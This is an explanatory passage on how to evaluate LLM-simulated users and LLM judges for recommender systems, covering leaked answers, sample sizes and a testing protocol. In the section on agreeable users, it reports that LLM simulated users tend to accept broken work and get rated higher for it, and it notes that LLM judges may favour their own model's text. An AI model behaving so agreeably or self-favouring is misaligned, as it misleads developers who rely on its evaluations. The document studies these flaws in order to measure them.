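Wang and colleagues used RecAgent to simulate a recommender that replaces some of its choices with random films. Variety increased, but the simulated users' satisfaction fell. A service could use such a simulation to rule out the worst settings before it tries any on people.

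The first objection is that if an LLM writes Mara's persona from a log that is mostly games, the simulated Mara will like games and approve of a feed full of them. Zhang and colleagues found that recommenders improved slightly on old logs after training on films the agents had watched, and they took this as evidence that the agents' choices reflect users' preferences. But the personas were based on the same users' histories, so the improvement may just come from information already in those histories.

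### Simulated users who give away the answer

In tests of conversational recommenders, the simulated user often has a film in mind that the system has to find. *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) found that a simulator called iEvaLM sometimes mentioned the film's title. In other cases, the title was already in the conversation history that the recommender received.

The table shows how often four systems had the right film in their top ten on one dataset, before and after Zhu and colleagues excluded successes that involved a leak.

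| System | All conversations | Without leaked successes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.9% | 27.1% |
| UniCRS | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| KBRD | 22.9% | 14.3% |
| BARCOR | 19.0% | 18.7% |

KBRD beats BARCOR only when conversations with leaked titles are counted. The corrected scores, which exclude those conversations, may be too low, because a system might have found some of the films without the leak. For example, if a system succeeds in 50 of 100 conversations and the title leaked in 30 of those 50, excluding the 30 leaves 20 successes in 70 conversations, or 29%.

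Many successes also came on the first turn, before the simulated user had said anything. Zhu and colleagues' own simulator is given only the target film's attributes until the system finds the film. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2025) instead proposes simulated users who have no target film and discover their preferences during the conversation.

### Agreeable users without regrets

LLMs tend to be cooperative, so a simulated user may accept recommendations that a person would reject. Common evaluation methods can miss this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users that work with AI agents on projects such as web apps. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six. Simulated users instructed to accept broken work even got higher combined scores from these methods than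 unaltered simulated users did. Zhou and colleagues' own method detected all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing where the others failed.

A recommender's developers could run a similar check by giving the simulated Mara another user's tastes. If the simulation's realism score doesn't fall, the score doesn't measure how closely it resembles the real Mara. *ConvApparel*, a dataset by Meshi, Balog and colleagues, contains people's conversations with good and bad recommenders and their own satisfaction ratings, so developers can check whether a simulated user is also less satisfied with the bad one.

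Simulated users also lack the impulses that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. A simulated user who always stops when she has had enough would benefit as much from a feed that strongly tempts people to keep scrolling as from a less tempting one, so the test would miss the harm to real people.

AlignUSER copies more of what people do, but its training treats every recorded choice as the better one. If Mara meant to stop at ten and was still watching at eleven, the LLM would have to explain why watching another clip suited her. The trained agent might then reproduce her late viewing without showing any sign of regret.

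### LLMs as judges

Developers also use LLMs to judge recommendations or whole sessions. An LLM can apply the same instructions to thousands of lists and check whether a list fits a written request, which a click count can't do.

Bougie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how human the simulated users seemed. On MovieLens, AlignUSER scored 4.53 out of 5 and Agent4Rec scored 3.04. They cite earlier work that found LLM judges about as reliable as human annotators, but they don't report checking GPT-4o's ratings against people's ratings of these sessions.

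There is some evidence from other tasks. In RecRM-Bench, an LLM's relevance labels agreed with experts' 77% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges can agree by chance. Suppose each calls 70% of the items relevant. They would then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time even if their judgements were unrelated. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

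κ = (0.77 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that agrees with experts may still disagree with the user, because an expert can tell whether a clip is about volcanoes but not whether Mara was glad she watched it. Judges may also favour text from their own model, a problem Zhou and colleagues note from earlier research, so the profiler and the judge should run on different models.

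### What experiments with people can show

In a randomised test, often called an A/B test, a service assigns users to different feeds by chance, so any difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the feeds. If a feed built from value profiles increases watch time by 3%, the profiles caused the increase, but the feed may just be harder to stop watching. To learn about values, the service also has to measure something closer to them, such as whether users would choose to keep the feed.

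An average can hide opposite effects. If the new feed raises satisfaction by half a point for half the users and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, the average doesn't change. The service should decide before the test which groups to compare, because some group will usually show a difference by chance.

A long-running holdout keeps a small share of users, perhaps 1%, on the old system for months while everyone else gets the changes. It can show whether an early gain came only from novelty, or whether many small changes add up to something users dislike. The old system has to train only on the holdout's data, or the new feed will affect both groups through the training data.

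The service also has to count the people who leave. Suppose it assigns 1,000 users to each feed:

| Feed | Still using it | Satisfied, among those still using it | Satisfied, among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 | 70% | 63% |
| New | 700 | 80% | 56% |

The new feed looks better in a survey of current users partly because more of its critics have left.

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their values, which they can't do with logs. If they also randomly assign people to feeds, they can tell whether a feed changed people's answers, but not whether people will act on those answers.

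Field studies follow people as they normally use a recommender, as the Twitter audit and the Compass study did. A researcher might learn that Mara watches game clips on the bus with her cousin, which would change how a profiler should interpret those views. But participants know someone is studying them, and small studies can't show how common a reason for watching is.

### How many people a test needs

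Suppose users rate their feed from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between people, is 1.5. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is then 0.45 points. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The test needs about 350 people in total, or about 440 if a fifth of them drop out. Halving the difference to 0.15 standard deviations quadruples the requirement to about 1,400 people before dropout, or 700 per group.

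The Compass study had eight people in one group and seven in the other. With groups that small, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

Having each person rate both feeds removes much of the variation between people. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 88 people in total are enough to detect the same difference of 0.3. But the first feed may affect how people judge the second, so half should see the feeds in the opposite order.

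### A protocol for testing a value profile

Suppose a service has a multi-agent system that writes value profiles and wants to know whether they are accurate and useful. It could recruit about 200 users who agree to take part and proceed as follows:

1. Ask users about their values with one of Schwartz's questionnaires before they see any profile, so that the profile can't influence their answers.
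2. Have the multi-agent system write a profile of each user from her log. Give a single model the same log and summaries, and have it write another in one call.
3. Repeat the questionnaire four weeks later.
4. Build a feed from each user's own profile and another from a different user's profile, with the same candidates and ranker. Swap profiles between people with similar viewing histories, or users may simply recognise their favourite topics.
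5. Show users the two feeds in random order, without saying which is which, and ask which one better fits what matters to them. Neither the users nor the staff running the session should know the answer.
6. Do the same with the multi-agent feed and the single-model feed.
7. Let users live with each feed for a week, then ask which they would keep.

Giving users the same questionnaire twice shows how closely a profile could match their answers. If their first answers correlate at 0.7 with their answers four weeks later, and their values haven't changed, even a perfect profile would correlate at only about 0.84 (√0.7) with either set. A profile that reaches 0.42 is therefore halfway to the practical maximum.

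With about 200 people, the blind comparison has 80% power if 60% of users really prefer the feed from their own profile. If 120 of the 200 choose it, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 67%. A result near 50% would make a large benefit unlikely, but it would not prove that the profiles make no difference.

The single-model comparison matters because Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo found no consistent benefit from extra agents on typical users. The service should decide in advance how it will interpret each result:

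| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Users prefer their own profile's feed, and the multi-agent feed beats the single-model feed | The profiles help, and the extra agents may be worth their cost |
| Users prefer their own profile's feed, but the multi-agent and single-model feeds do equally well | Keep the profiles and use one model |
| The profiles match users' answers, but users don't prefer their own profile's feed | The ranker ignores the profiles, or these values matter little for choosing clips |
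| Users prefer their own profile's feed, but the profiles don't match their answers | The profiles capture something useful, such as style or pace, but probably not values |
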